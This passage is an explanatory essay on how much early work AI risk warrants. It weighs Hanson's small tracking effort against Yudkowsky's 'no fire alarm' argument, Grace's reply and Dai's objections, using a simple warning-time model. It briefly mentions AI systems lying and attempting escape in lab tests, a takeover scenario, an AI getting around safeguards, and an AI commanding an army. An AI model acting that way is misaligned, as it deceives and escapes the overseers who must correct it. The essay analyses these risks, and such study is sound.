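# Is a small tracking effort enough? How many researchers should watch for signs of a future threat

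## The question, and when a small tracking effort can be enough

People can foresee some problems long before they have to deal with them, such as an asteroid strike, the spread of a new virus, or harm from a technology that nobody has built yet. They can start work on such a problem at once, or leave it to a few specialists who watch for signs that it is coming and call in others when signs appear. Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since at least 2014 about when to do each kind of work, including whether a few watchers are enough.

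In a short 2019 comment on the forum LessWrong, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote that for any problem people will eventually want to work on, a few should work on it now "just so someone is tracking the problem", ready to tell everyone else if they see signs of it coming soon. He added that he saw people calling for much more than this "minimal tracking effort". He was replying to *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019) by Wei Dai, a computer engineer. Dai had drafted that post in 2017 as an answer to Hanson's *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), in which Hanson said that the main reason for society to worry about AI risk now was a single scenario, the sudden takeover of the world by one AI system. Dai's post listed several other reasons for urgency.

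Hanson's reply contains a judgement about dates and a rule about staffing, and a reader can accept either without the other. He judged that AI able to match people in every area was not remotely close in 2019, and that those who thought they saw signs of it were mistaken. The rule applies to any distant problem, including one whose date nobody can guess. Someone who accepts the rule but rejects the judgement will ask whether the watchers raised the alarm in time. Dai objected mainly to the rule. He wrote that even if such AI were a century or more away, the safest ways of controlling it seemed to depend on solving hard philosophical problems, which might take that long.

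### Four kinds of effort

"Working on AI risk" can mean at least four different activities, and people who argue about whether there is too much of it often mean different ones.

- **Tracking** means following a possible problem and telling others when it seems to be coming. The people with this job form the tracking effort, and each of them is a watcher. They look for signs: observations that should noticeably raise the estimated chance that the problem is near.
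- **Building a research field** means recruiting and training people, raising money and creating posts, so that more people can do useful work later.
- **Solving the problem itself** means, in the case of AI, research on how to make a very capable system do what people want and remain under their control.
- **Preparing a response** means settling beforehand who will do what if a given sign appears, and getting ready whatever they will need.

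No writer in the debate uses exactly this division, though several use parts of it. Robin Hanson separated solving actual problems from thinking in general terms about problems that might appear in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI. When asked about field-building, he thought it was too early, but said it might be time to set up a tracking system, which could trigger field-building later.

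The philosopher Toby Ord divided the work differently in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He separated direct work on a specific risk from work that increases the labour available later and from "course setting", which means finding out whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction. Tracking would fall more or less under course setting. Holden Karnofsky, who moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to a think tank in 2024, divided the work another way. His list of research topics in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) puts catching early warning signs of dangerous AI capabilities under one heading and protective measures under another.

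One person can do several of these jobs, and a watcher probably has to. Hanson told his interviewers that people cannot ask whether it is time to work on a problem unless they are already working on it to some extent, since the question takes skill in the subject. But a thousand researchers could spend their careers improving one safety technique without any of them tracking how near the danger is, or having anyone to report to if they noticed something. The number of people in AI safety is therefore a poor measure of the size of the tracking effort, and the case for more safety researchers needs a separate argument from the case for more watchers.

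### The condition

Whether tracking is enough by itself depends on four lengths of time.

- **Warning time (W)** runs from the first detectable sign to the moment when it is too late to act, that is, the moment by which a solution has to be in place.
- **Recognition delay (D)** runs from the first detectable sign to the point where the watchers have recognised it and reported it.
- **Decision delay (A)** runs from the watchers' report to a decision by others to act.
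- **Response time (R)** is the time that people then need to solve or contain the problem.

The three delays use up the warning one after another. Tracking alone is enough only if

**W ≥ D + A + R.**

The letters are this report's notation; Hanson and his critics don't use them. But the idea behind them appeared in the 2019 discussion, where a commenter under Dai's post wrote that even if things change fast, waiting still makes sense as long as the warning is long enough and people can move resources to the problem quickly enough. If the watchers miss the sign altogether, or if nobody acts on their report, then D or A is infinite and the condition fails however long the warning is.

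Suppose that the first detectable sign comes ten years before the deadline. The watchers take two years to recognise and report it, governments and companies take one year to decide, and the work takes five. That adds up to eight years, with two to spare, and a small tracking effort has done all that anyone needed from it. (These figures are invented, and they are not estimates for AI or for anything else.)

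If the warning lasted only four years and the work still took five, the work would finish a year too late even if watchers recognised the sign on the day it appeared and the government decided to act that afternoon. No number of watchers would be enough in this case, because watchers mainly shorten the delay D, which cannot fall below zero.

Between these two cases, the number of watchers can decide the outcome. If A is one year and R is five, a warning shorter than six years is too short for any tracking effort to suffice alone. If the present watchers need two years to recognise a sign, a warning of eight years or more is long enough without adding staff. Extra watchers make the difference only when W is between six and eight years. With a seven-year warning, the world would be ready one year late with the present staff, and exactly on time with a larger staff that halved D. Nobody knows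 beforehand what W will be, so a sensible number of watchers depends partly on how likely it is to fall in that range.

A better instrument or test can, however, lengthen W by making an earlier sign detectable, and a watcher may be the person who develops it. W also gets longer if the threat is something people are making and they make it more slowly.

### What the other kinds of effort change

Early research shortens R because work finished before the warning does not have to be done after it. How much it helps depends on how the work can be divided. Take a job of 100 person-years. Twenty people could finish it in five years and a hundred people in one, if all the parts can proceed at the same time. But if the job contains a chain of steps that takes four years however many people work on it, R cannot fall below four years. Ord calls this property serial depth, and compares it to a skyscraper,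 where builders must complete the structure of one storey before they start the next. Research done before the warning can remove some steps from the chain. Ord was less certain of this factor than of any other in his essay, and he also saw a danger that early work may address the wrong problem and leave R unchanged.

Field-building also affects the response time, R, but in a different way. If the people who will do the work still have to learn the subject when the alarm comes, R includes the time they spend learning. An existing field removes some of that time.

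Agreements made in advance shorten A. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated sign appears. For instance, a company might promise to keep a model under tighter security if tests show that the model can substantially help someone make a weapon. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) presents such promises as a way to prepare for AI risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. The parties argue before the sign appears, so if the promise holds, they have little left to argue about afterwards. Material preparations, such as secure facilities or trained staff on call, shorten R instead.

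The table applies these changes to the same invented example.

| Case | W | D | A | R | Years to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long warning | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Middling warning | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Middling warning, more watchers | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Short warning | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Short warning, more watchers and early research | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Long warning, slow decision | 10 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
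| Long warning, response agreed in advance | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

In the slow-decision case, the warning is long and the watchers are as quick as in the first row, yet the world still misses the deadline because others take four years to decide. Hiring more watchers could help a little by bringing the report forward, but an agreement that cut the decision time to one year would save three years.

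The sum is simpler than any real case. Some people will start work before any formal decision, so the delays can overlap, and the condition then overstates the time needed. The four quantities also affect one another. Watchers can shorten D by reporting weaker signs, but decision-makers may take longer to decide on these, which would lengthen A and offset part of the gain. Weak signs also produce more false alarms (warnings of a kind of threat that then doesn't appear), which may slow the next decision. R may shrink even without early research if tools and knowledge improve in the meantime, and Hanson gives weight to this possibility.

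### AGI, foom and lumpiness

Arguments about the length of W often use three terms from the AI debate. The first, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. It is the usual name for the development that the watchers are supposed to see coming.

Foom is a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes everyone else with little or no warning. In Hanson's 2017 description, a small team finds a large improvement to its system's design, the improved system helps the team find more, and within hours to months the team and its AI are more powerful than the rest of the world combined. If the start of that process is the first sign anyone could detect, W is a matter of months at most, and a response that takes years will come too late. Hanson accepts this and grants that foom would justify work now if it were likely to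 happen soon, but he disagrees about how probable it is.

Still, the speed of a change doesn't determine how much warning comes before it. A comet strikes in moments, but astronomers may have seen it coming for years. A very rapid change in AI could likewise follow a long period of clear signs, and a slow one could start from something nobody thought to measure.

Lumpiness is the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. Bergal (2019) reported in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* that Hanson was particularly interested in it, and it relates fairly directly to W. If AGI needs ten thousand small advances, watchers can follow them and get some idea of how many remain, but if it needs one great discovery, the year before that discovery may look like any other. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the post that prompted Dai to publish his old draft, Hanson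 (2019) argued that a sudden local foom is unlikely because innovation is rarely that lumpy.

### Where the four positions differ

Hanson's argument requires W to be long, and he expects it to be long because he expects progress to come in small steps. It also requires R to be short once people start to act. In the discussion with Dai, he held that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it rather than on time, so a large late effort could make up for a small early one. He says little about A in his comment, beyond assuming that the rest of us will listen when the watchers speak.

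People who want substantial work before any clear sign think R is long or W is short, and some also expect long delays in between. Dai is the clearest example of someone who thinks R is long. He called it "pretty hopeless" to begin only at a clear ten-year warning. Hanson doubted the philosophical work would be much use, and replied that people could do plenty once they saw the actual form of the systems. They disagreed only about R, and better watching would not settle that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), emphasized D and A. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his essay on the lack of a fire alarm for AGI, where he warned that people who do not act under uncertainty will, at best, act when it is too late to help much.

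Nobody knows when the danger will arrive, so nobody knows how much time a warning will leave. For this reason, Ord and his Oxford colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt would do some kinds of work now and others later. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt argued for giving extra weight to the possibility that AI comes soon, even if it is less likely, because no one will have time to work on that case later. In terms of the condition, W is uncertain and R depends on which work people have done by the time the sign appears. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord again concluded that people should plan a portfolio of work for a wide range of dates.

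Karnofsky's proposal is mainly relevant to A. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, he counts it as an advantage of if-then commitments that people who disagree sharply about whether the danger is near can still agree on what they would do if a particular sign appeared. Karnofsky (2024) later listed six possible AI capabilities as candidates for advance preparation and commitments in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Somebody still has to test for those capabilities and report the results, so such commitments need a tracking effort.

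## The case that a small tracking effort is enough

Hanson told AI Impacts in September 2019 that, with most things, people should wait until the thing appears in a substantial form before they try to foresee its problems, and that anyone who wants to start earlier has to argue that their case is an exception. He expected AI to become a large part of the world and to deserve a good deal of effort eventually, but he doubted that the time had come.

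Hanson made the argument in the interview, in the comments under *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, and again three years later in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson 2022), where he asked his critics to show him what he was missing. Some copies of the comment thread leave out the names, so the authorship needs checking. LessWrong's list, *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, includes his comment about waiting for "the actual form of relevant systems". In the reply beneath it, Dai quotes back to Hanson his line about trading resources today for more resources later. The comment with the tracking rule is also his, because its writer explains what he had meant by the "main reason for concern", which was Hanson's claim in 2017. The evidence is weaker for the comment that total resources matter more than time, but he very probably wrote it, since it repeats his argument about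 saved resources almost word for word.

### Why later work should be worth more

In 2019 nobody knew how a very capable AI system would be built, how it would fit into the economy, or on what terms people would buy and use it. Hanson expected all this to become clearer. An hour of analysis should do more good once analysts know these facts than while they are still guessing.

In the 2022 essay, Hanson also wrote that investing money now instead of spending it would leave far more for analysis later. He gave no figures, but at a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, a dollar becomes about $1.63 after ten years, $2.65 after twenty and $11.50 after fifty. If knowledge of real systems also makes each dollar of work twice as useful, a funder gets about five times as much useful analysis by waiting twenty years and 23 times as much by waiting fifty.

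Compound interest adds little if AGI is only ten years away, so this step in the argument depends largely on Hanson's belief that AGI was at least a century away. It also works better for money than for people because, as Dai objected, a researcher who stays out of the field today does not cause more researchers to appear later.

### Concrete designs and the year 1000

Hanson thinks people can do little useful safety work until they have a particular design in front of them. Engineers working on a large nuclear plant go through the plan and ask what would happen if this strut broke, that pipe burst, or both failed together, and they change the design where the answer is bad. This is a kind of foresight, since most of the failures they study never occur. But Hanson told AI Impacts that people almost never do this from a sparse and abstract description of a system.

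Hanson also expects most failures to be small at first. Engineers could wait for car crashes before working out how to deal with them, because each crash was local and killed few people. The 2022 essay applies this to an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of an army is a harder case, and Hanson accepts that it might do substantial damage before its government could cut off its supplies. He compares this to a coup, a danger that societies already know and, he thinks, usually handle well enough. He doesn't show that the same methods would work against a system much more capable than any general, although he points out that such a system would have AI competitors and that humans would have AI advisers.

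Hanson illustrated how strange very early work can look by asking his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with today's major problems, such as nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. They would have had to start a research field on nuclear annihilation more than nine centuries before anyone split the atom. They might have said that rival powers sometimes do better to agree not to build a weapon, but he couldn't see what else they could usefully have done. He concluded that people should build up a field just before they want to use it.

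The thought experiment is persuasive because we know how events turned out. In 2019, nobody knew whether AI's situation was more like that of 1000 or 1930. If a useful field takes twenty years to build, it is sensible to found one thirty years ahead and absurd to do so nine hundred years ahead. Hanson more or less grants this, saying that field-building needs an argument that the time it takes roughly matches the time left. The example shows that early work can be useless if the problem is far enough away, but he needs a separate reason to think that AGI is that far away, or at least that people will see it coming.

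### Lumpiness and the length of the warning

Suppose AGI will come in a single jump that could happen in any year, and the average wait is 200 years. The chance is then about half a percent each year. Hanson told AI Impacts that half a percent for next year would be "pretty high", and that in that case people had better do something now.

If AGI needs many separate steps, the quick ones and the slow ones tend to average out. Hanson said loosely that the whole might then take 10 percent more or 10 percent less than expected. A simple model gives the same figure. Let AGI need *n* equal steps, one after another, where the chance of completing the current step is the same at every moment, and let the whole take 200 years on average. The standard deviation of the total, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is then

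**200 / √n years.**

If the average wait for AGI is 200 years, the standard deviation is 200 years with one step and 20 years, or 10 percent of the average, with a hundred. The chance that AGI arrives within the first ten years falls even faster, from about 5 percent with one step to 0.5 percent with two and less than one in a billion with ten.

But the model starts with no steps completed. If 95 of the hundred steps are already complete, the last five take only ten years on average, even if each step is small. Hanson acknowledged that people who have no idea how close they are should still expect AGI at a more or less random time. He therefore also had to claim that we can tell roughly how far we have come. For this he relied on people with decades of experience in AI, who, according to him, fairly uniformly said that they were not close.

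He also distrusted the estimates of 40 or 50 years that researchers tend to give when asked about AI in general, because people neglect messy details when they think about distant, abstract things. He preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in twenty years. Their answers had led him in 2012 to put AGI at least a century away. Bergal thought that his long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people working on AI risk.

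Hanson's most concrete measure for the claim that progress comes in small steps was citations. The most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, he said, and the distribution looks the same in every academic field, even in mathematics, with its reputation for great theorems. He also recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, which improved fairly smoothly. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they work, which spreads out their effect. In the 2022 essay, Hanson added that jumps in narrow technologies average out over a broad category such as energy or transport, and that "mental tasks" is broader still.

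The citation evidence seems weak for this purpose, because how often a paper is cited may have little to do with how much it added to what machines can do. AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, is more relevant. Hanson admitted that it was a lump, though no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He recalled an analysis in which its ability was off trend when plotted against time but on trend when plotted against the computing resources that went into Go. That is a good reason to doubt that its makers had found some secret of intelligence. It is less reassuring for watchers, because warning time is measured in years, and a sudden rise in spending on computers can make ability jump in a short time even if it grows smoothly with computing resources, so they would have to track spending too.

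His account of human evolution has a similar difficulty. He draws on a literature in which human brains differ from those of chimpanzees by several modest improvements, which together let people copy one another and accumulate knowledge over generations. He takes this as evidence against a single great discovery about intelligence. But he also says these improvements carried humans over a threshold, after which they advanced rapidly. If AI can cross a similar threshold, each improvement may look unremarkable to the watchers until the last one has very large effects.

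Hanson said he would change his mind if better architectures, or overall designs, turned out to improve AI performance by a large factor. To test this, researchers could build systems with different architectures and separately vary the effort that goes into each. A 10 percent improvement from a better architecture would hardly affect when AGI comes or how suddenly, but an improvement by a factor of 10 or 100 could let one team suddenly leave all the others behind. His impression, from years as an AI researcher, was that most good systems were good because people had put a lot of work into them.

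### What the conclusion depends on

Early signs are useful only if people can still do the work after the signs appear. In the *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* thread, the commenter who discussed total resources argued that this is possible. Some problems have "intrinsic clocks", the commenter wrote, but AI safety does not look like one of them, so heavy spending can make R small. The commenter offered no evidence for this, and several people in the thread doubted it.

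The argument depends mostly on these last two steps, early signs and a response that money can speed up. Growing knowledge and savings are a good reason to prefer late work to early work, provided there is time for late work. If progress comes in sudden jumps, or if nobody can tell how many steps remain, the savings may still be unspent when the deadline passes. If the work involves many steps that must be done one after another, even a very well-funded programme will finish too late. The argument also depends on somebody acting on the watchers' report.

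Hanson accepts that foom would defeat the argument for a small tracking effort, because people would have to act before foom began and nobody knows when that would be. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* he recalled giving foom a much lower probability than Yudkowsky did, and in the interview he said the probability was not zero.

However, even an unlikely scenario can justify substantial early work, and Hanson doesn't say how probable one must be before he would start. His general rule is to divide effort among possible futures roughly in proportion to their probability, with a little extra for those with extreme consequences. He would keep the extra small because people can't judge how extreme a scenario is until they have explored it. In 2022, Hanson wrote that he didn't mind groups with small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios. He was puzzled that many experts rejected Yudkowsky's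 extreme scenarios but still treated AI risk as a priority. He asked why early work on controlling AI would be especially valuable if AI is not unusually lumpy.

### Why the number is never zero

A small tracking effort still needs some people, because only those skilled in the subject can judge when to start. In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson asked for a core of people who think about the problem "at least, in related areas", which seems to leave room for AI researchers who watch for signs alongside other work.

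His figures refer to more than one kind of work. When asked for the ideal number of people, he said that the world is big and AI will eventually be a big thing, so "a dozen could be fine". He could imagine justifying 100 if their work also advanced other subjects, as he thought people worried about AI had done in decision theory, the study of rational choice, which had been stuck. Later in the interview, he said that 100 people were probably enough, and ten might be, for abstract thinking about what might go wrong with AI and what approaches might help.

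The dozen is the figure closest to a tracking effort as defined here, while the ten and the hundred include early conceptual research. Hanson didn't calculate any of these figures, and he said a precise answer would be hard to give.

He was less worried about the number of researchers than about the tens or hundreds of thousands of people who think about the future as a sideline. He said far too many of them concentrate on AI risk, which they can do little about. He would have counted it as "a big win" if 100 researchers worked on AI risk and everyone else talked about other possible futures. Someone could agree with him about this and still want several hundred researchers working on AI risk.

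### The tracking system, and whom to believe

Hanson only outlined the tracking system that would tell people when to begin field-building or a public campaign. Experts would keep a list of the hard problems that AI still had to solve and judge how close each was to being solved. Others would measure the size of advances in AI, weighted by importance, to see whether they were getting larger.

Hanson had been working on a third kind of data himself. O*NET, a database of American occupations, includes ratings of how automated about 800 kinds of job are, on a scale of one to five. He could predict about half of the variation in these ratings from some 25 mundane features of the jobs, and the pattern had hardly changed in twenty years. If it did change, people tracking it might notice. Elsewhere, he proposed tracking the share of world income spent on computer hardware and software, and the share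 of useful tasks that computers do.

The economic measures would probably give a late warning. They change after firms have bought a system and reorganised work around it, by which time it may have existed in a laboratory for a while. Hanson admitted that his job data track the actual effects of automation, not extreme possibilities, and that most automation has nothing to do with AI research. A watcher who relied on such data could miss a dangerous system that nobody had yet put on sale. The expert list and the measurements of AI advances look more useful for detecting such a system.

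Hanson's own warning about experts raises a further difficulty. He wrote in the 2019 thread that most researchers call for more funding for their own field, so the rest of us can't make a habit of believing them. That is reasonable advice to a funder. But the people skilled enough to judge whether AGI is near will often work in the field that would get the money, and if everyone discounts what they say, a correct warning may bring no action. One remedy would be to pay watchers the same whatever they report and give any new research money to other people. Hanson doesn't propose this, though it would meet his objection fairly directly.

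He also feared that years of early alarms would use up the public's trust, as he thought had happened with enthusiasts for space colonization. He told AI Impacts that a hundred cautious experts could more easily keep their credibility without 100,000 fans shouting alongside them. His example was computer security, where the experts are roughly right and speak with the proper caveats, but most firms have more immediate business concerns and ignore them. This example somewhat weakens the assumption that people will respond when a few sober specialists speak up.

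### What he has said since

Hanson kept to this argument in later statements. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him writing that efforts to control AI ventures work best "when based on actual experience with concrete fielded systems". His comparison is now with people in 1500 trying to control twentieth-century weapons and organisations, and saving resources is still among his main recommendations for the present. His essay *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023) again discusses the fear of foom. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader objected that the worried answers in a survey also covered many slower scenarios.

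Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called "What 2026 looks like", and Hanson asked him why anyone should work ahead of time to prepare for it. Kokotajlo answered that the catastrophe would probably come just after the story ended, in about 2027 or 2028, once chatbots could plan strategically. Hanson replied that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but doubted they would naturally form a coalition against humans. This objection could hold even if AGI were close.

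In another exchange, he argued that an AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth, since it becomes superintelligent only after that growth. Here he relies on owners, as well as any official watchers, to see the signs. One critic replied that companies had no good way to measure a model's dangerous qualities, and nothing like a circuit-breaker to stop its training if those qualities appeared.

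As of 2023, Hanson still thought that most of the effort should wait. He made these statements before the AI systems of the past three years, and they don't show whether he would count anything in those systems as a sign of the threat.

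## The case for substantial work before the signs

Two separate arguments support doing a good deal of work before anyone sees a clear sign of AGI. The argument from disputed signs is that people will be able to dispute every sign until very late, so anyone who waits for a clear one will wait too long. The argument from slow work is that the work may take longer than any warning lasts. Writers often treat the two as one because both recommend starting now, but a reader can accept either and reject the other. For example, the argument from slow work would be just as strong if governments acted on every report within a week.

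### Smoke and fire alarms

Yudkowsky made the argument from disputed signs in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He noted that fire alarms go off so often without a fire that hearing one is weaker evidence of fire than seeing smoke come from under a door. Yet people who would hesitate over the smoke leave when the alarm rings. He argued that this is because the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. People who only see smoke don't know what others will think if they react.

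His evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Latane and Darley, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). In Yudkowsky's summary, students filled out a questionnaire in a room as smoke began to flow in. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students who sat with two actors pretending not to care. The experimenters also tested eight groups of three students without actors, and five of the groups did nothing, even when the smoke was making them cough.

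If students in groups had responded as often as students did alone, at least one student would have responded in about 98 percent of groups of three (1 − 0.25³). Only three of the eight groups responded. Even with so few groups, the gap is much too wide to be chance.

Latane and Darley's work suggests two reasons why company has this effect. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a summary of the research, calls them diffusion of responsibility and social inhibition. People in a group may assume that someone else will deal with the problem, or they may be unsure and take their cue from others who are doing nothing. Telling watchers in a tracking effort that reporting is their job should remove most of the diffusion of responsibility, but calm colleagues can still inhibit them, so it would be sensible to ask watchers for their judgements separately, before they talk to one another.

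### Why Yudkowsky expects no agreed signal

Yudkowsky expects signs before AGI arrives, but ones that people can always argue about. He also sees a substantial chance that a secret project will develop AGI and that outsiders will notice only at the end.

He first gives examples from history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside such projects know even less. A technology arrives when the best-informed people have all the pieces, and someone with average knowledge of the field will think more pieces are missing than really are.

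Yudkowsky uses the two famous misses to argue that a technology two years away can feel just as remote as one fifty years away. This is a narrower claim than one about how often experts miss, which two cases can't show. The feeling can be the same even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, someone rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up should expect to need twenty more rolls on average before every roll, including the last.

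The die behaves like the one-step model of AGI, in which people can't use the time they have already waited to estimate how much is left. If AGI took a hundred steps that watchers could count, forecasts would improve as the steps were completed. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about warning largely because they disagree about whether people can track progress in this way. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can count the steps, so people still won't know how many more they need after the next breakthrough. Hanson thinks experienced researchers can tell roughly how far the field has come.

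Yudkowsky had tried to find out how much the confident experts knew. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. AI systems at the time got 50 to 60 percent of these right, and the panellist did not expect 80 or 90 percent within two years. A few months later, an unexpected breakthrough brought the score closer to 80 percent, and the prediction still held but looked much less safe.

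He also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues (2017). Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50 percent chance of this within 44 years. Others were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and they gave the same chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky concluded from such a large gap between the answers to two nearly identical questions that the respondents had no real estimate to give. The gap is slightly weaker evidence for this than it looks, because those asked about occupations had first dated the automation of several particular jobs and may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent.

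Even a striking success by an AI system leaves room for argument, because people may be learning partly that the test was easier than they thought. The first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Researchers mostly learned from Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997 that a computer could play chess without any general method of thinking. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was a more serious sign because its methods were more general, but he said that neither he nor anyone else knew whether a win at Go meant that AGI was ten years away.

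Several leading scientists whose views he had read would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI impressed them as really intelligent. The first would come too late to be a very useful warning. The second may never come, since laboratories pay their best people to do what is still difficult. As for the third, many people now find chatbots intelligent in conversation, but they still disagree about how near AGI is.

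Yudkowsky concluded that there would be no unmistakable sign before a working AGI existed. Hanson's rule could still work if a few people could judge doubtful signs and others trusted their judgment, since a report from them might then serve as an alarm. Yudkowsky answers that even if someone can time such a development correctly, others can't tell that person from the enthusiasts and the professional sceptics. Hanson makes this problem harder by advising people to discount experts who call for more money for their own field.

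Yudkowsky also asked anyone who plans to wait for a schedule of what work they would start and how long before the event. In an example he borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, astronomers see an alien fleet that will land in thirty years, and people start thinking about it that day. He wrote that someone without a schedule is only procrastinating. This seems a fair demand of Hanson, who describes what the watchers might measure but not which measurements should trigger which work. Yudkowsky suggested that people who plan to start later spend a couple of hours every six months writing the best safety plan they can devise with current technology, and publish it. A small tracking effort could easily do that too.

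### Grace's reply: slow action instead of none

Katja Grace (2021), the AI Impacts researcher who led the survey, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but rejects the part about alarms. She tentatively accepts that people hide their fear when others are watching, and so take fewer precautions. But she thinks a single event very rarely frees them from this, even in a real fire.

She points out that fire alarms often fail to get people moving. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rings as well, and the participant sitting with actors still stays in the room. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for someone to tell them what to do. She also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals, though she isn't sure that embarrassment explains the deaths.

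Her evidence is a few films, one disaster and a collection of tweets about ignored alarms. These show that alarms can fail, but not how often they work. They also do little to weaken Yudkowsky's main claim, because if even real alarms cannot reliably get people to act despite embarrassment, the outlook for AI might be worse than he thought.

Her stronger objection is to his view that people won't act until an alarm sounds. She thinks that evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for the next. If most people believed the world was flat and felt awkward about saying otherwise, they could still come to the right view gradually, with no single event that settled it. Being watched slows this process, but people still act, and they can choose how early to do so. The lack of an alarm is therefore not a reason to act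 before one is convinced. She would instead have people allow for the general bias towards looking calm, and try to reduce it.

Grace admits that this process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". She also doesn't estimate how long it takes, which is what someone deciding whether to rely on watchers would most like to know. Yudkowsky expects the decision delay A to last until it is too late to help much, while Grace expects it to be finite but longer than it should be. According to a summary posted with her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, she ends by suspecting a cause broader than fear of looking scared, though many of her possible explanations would still make people less cautious when observed.

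She suggests that a real alarm may help because it is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, so a cautious person can point to it when others scoff. She compares this to a hypochondriac having a good pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen. A published test of AI systems, with a threshold set in advance, could similarly make a watcher's report easier to defend, even if it didn't convince everybody.

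### Clear warnings and bad responses

Yudkowsky has since put more emphasis on how people would respond to a warning. The web page *Will there be warning shots?* allows that a large and fairly clear warning may come, but argues that people could easily waste it. The page is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI.

The authors argue that early signs will look harmless because AI systems may do nothing plainly alarming while they are too weak to be dangerous. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) does not destroy a tenth of the planet. In August 2025, the authors judged that the world had barely reacted to AI systems lying and trying to escape in laboratory tests.

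They argue that a real disaster would almost certainly involve a much weaker AI than the one they fear, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt. People could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used an AI to design a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the world now needed more capable AI to defend against epidemics, or that a smarter model would have recognised the trick that got round its safeguards.

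The *If Anyone Builds It* page uses Covid-19 as its main precedent. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts already worried about laboratory leaks and about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Nobody has established whether a leak started the pandemic, but the page argues that even a small chance should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments. It says most of this research was continuing in 2025, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

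The Covid precedent is better evidence about how governments prevent the next disaster than about how they respond to a present one. Governments did a great deal, well or badly, about the virus itself, and much less about a disputed possible cause of the pandemic. An AI accident might resemble either the virus or the disputed cause. If the accident's cause were plain and the threat still growing, the Covid precedent would be less discouraging than the authors suggest.

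The book's other example is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included overthrowing the government of Iraq, a country largely unconnected with them. Some officials had already wanted to do this and used the attacks as an opportunity. On this view, a warning helps whoever already has a plan. The 2017 essay urged people to do technical research on making AI safe, whereas the book argues that governments should be ready to halt the development of the most capable AI. That requires people in government who have prepared a response and a public that already knows what the warning is about, and adding researchers would not meet that need.

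### Work that takes longer than the warning

Dai's replies to Hanson would stand even if everyone recognised the signs at once and agreed on what they meant. His original list in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* was meant to show that AI could be dangerous without foom:

- Property rights may not protect people from AI systems much more capable than they are, even if many such systems exist and none takes over suddenly.
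- Giving an AI the right values, and keeping them from drifting, may make it costly to design and run. If developers released AI without these safeguards first, safer AI might never catch up.
- AI's control of the economy may grow at a pace that is slow for the machines but quick for people.
- Very capable AI may be able to change what people believe and value, so someone whose property is safe could still lose control of their own mind.

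Hanson answered that it could still be better to wait, as long as people would have some warning, and more knowledge and resources by then. This seems right as a reply to the list, which gives reasons to expect trouble, because even a serious problem can be one to tackle later. Dai needed something more to show that the problem was urgent, and he offered three further points.

The first was his worry about hard philosophical problems that might take a century or more to solve. Suppose that AGI is 100 years away and that the philosophy takes 60 years, however many people work on it. Philosophers would have to start within 40 years. A clear ten-year warning would come 50 years after that date, and a perfect tracking effort would have made no difference. (The figures are only an illustration, and Dai gave no estimate of his own beyond the century.)

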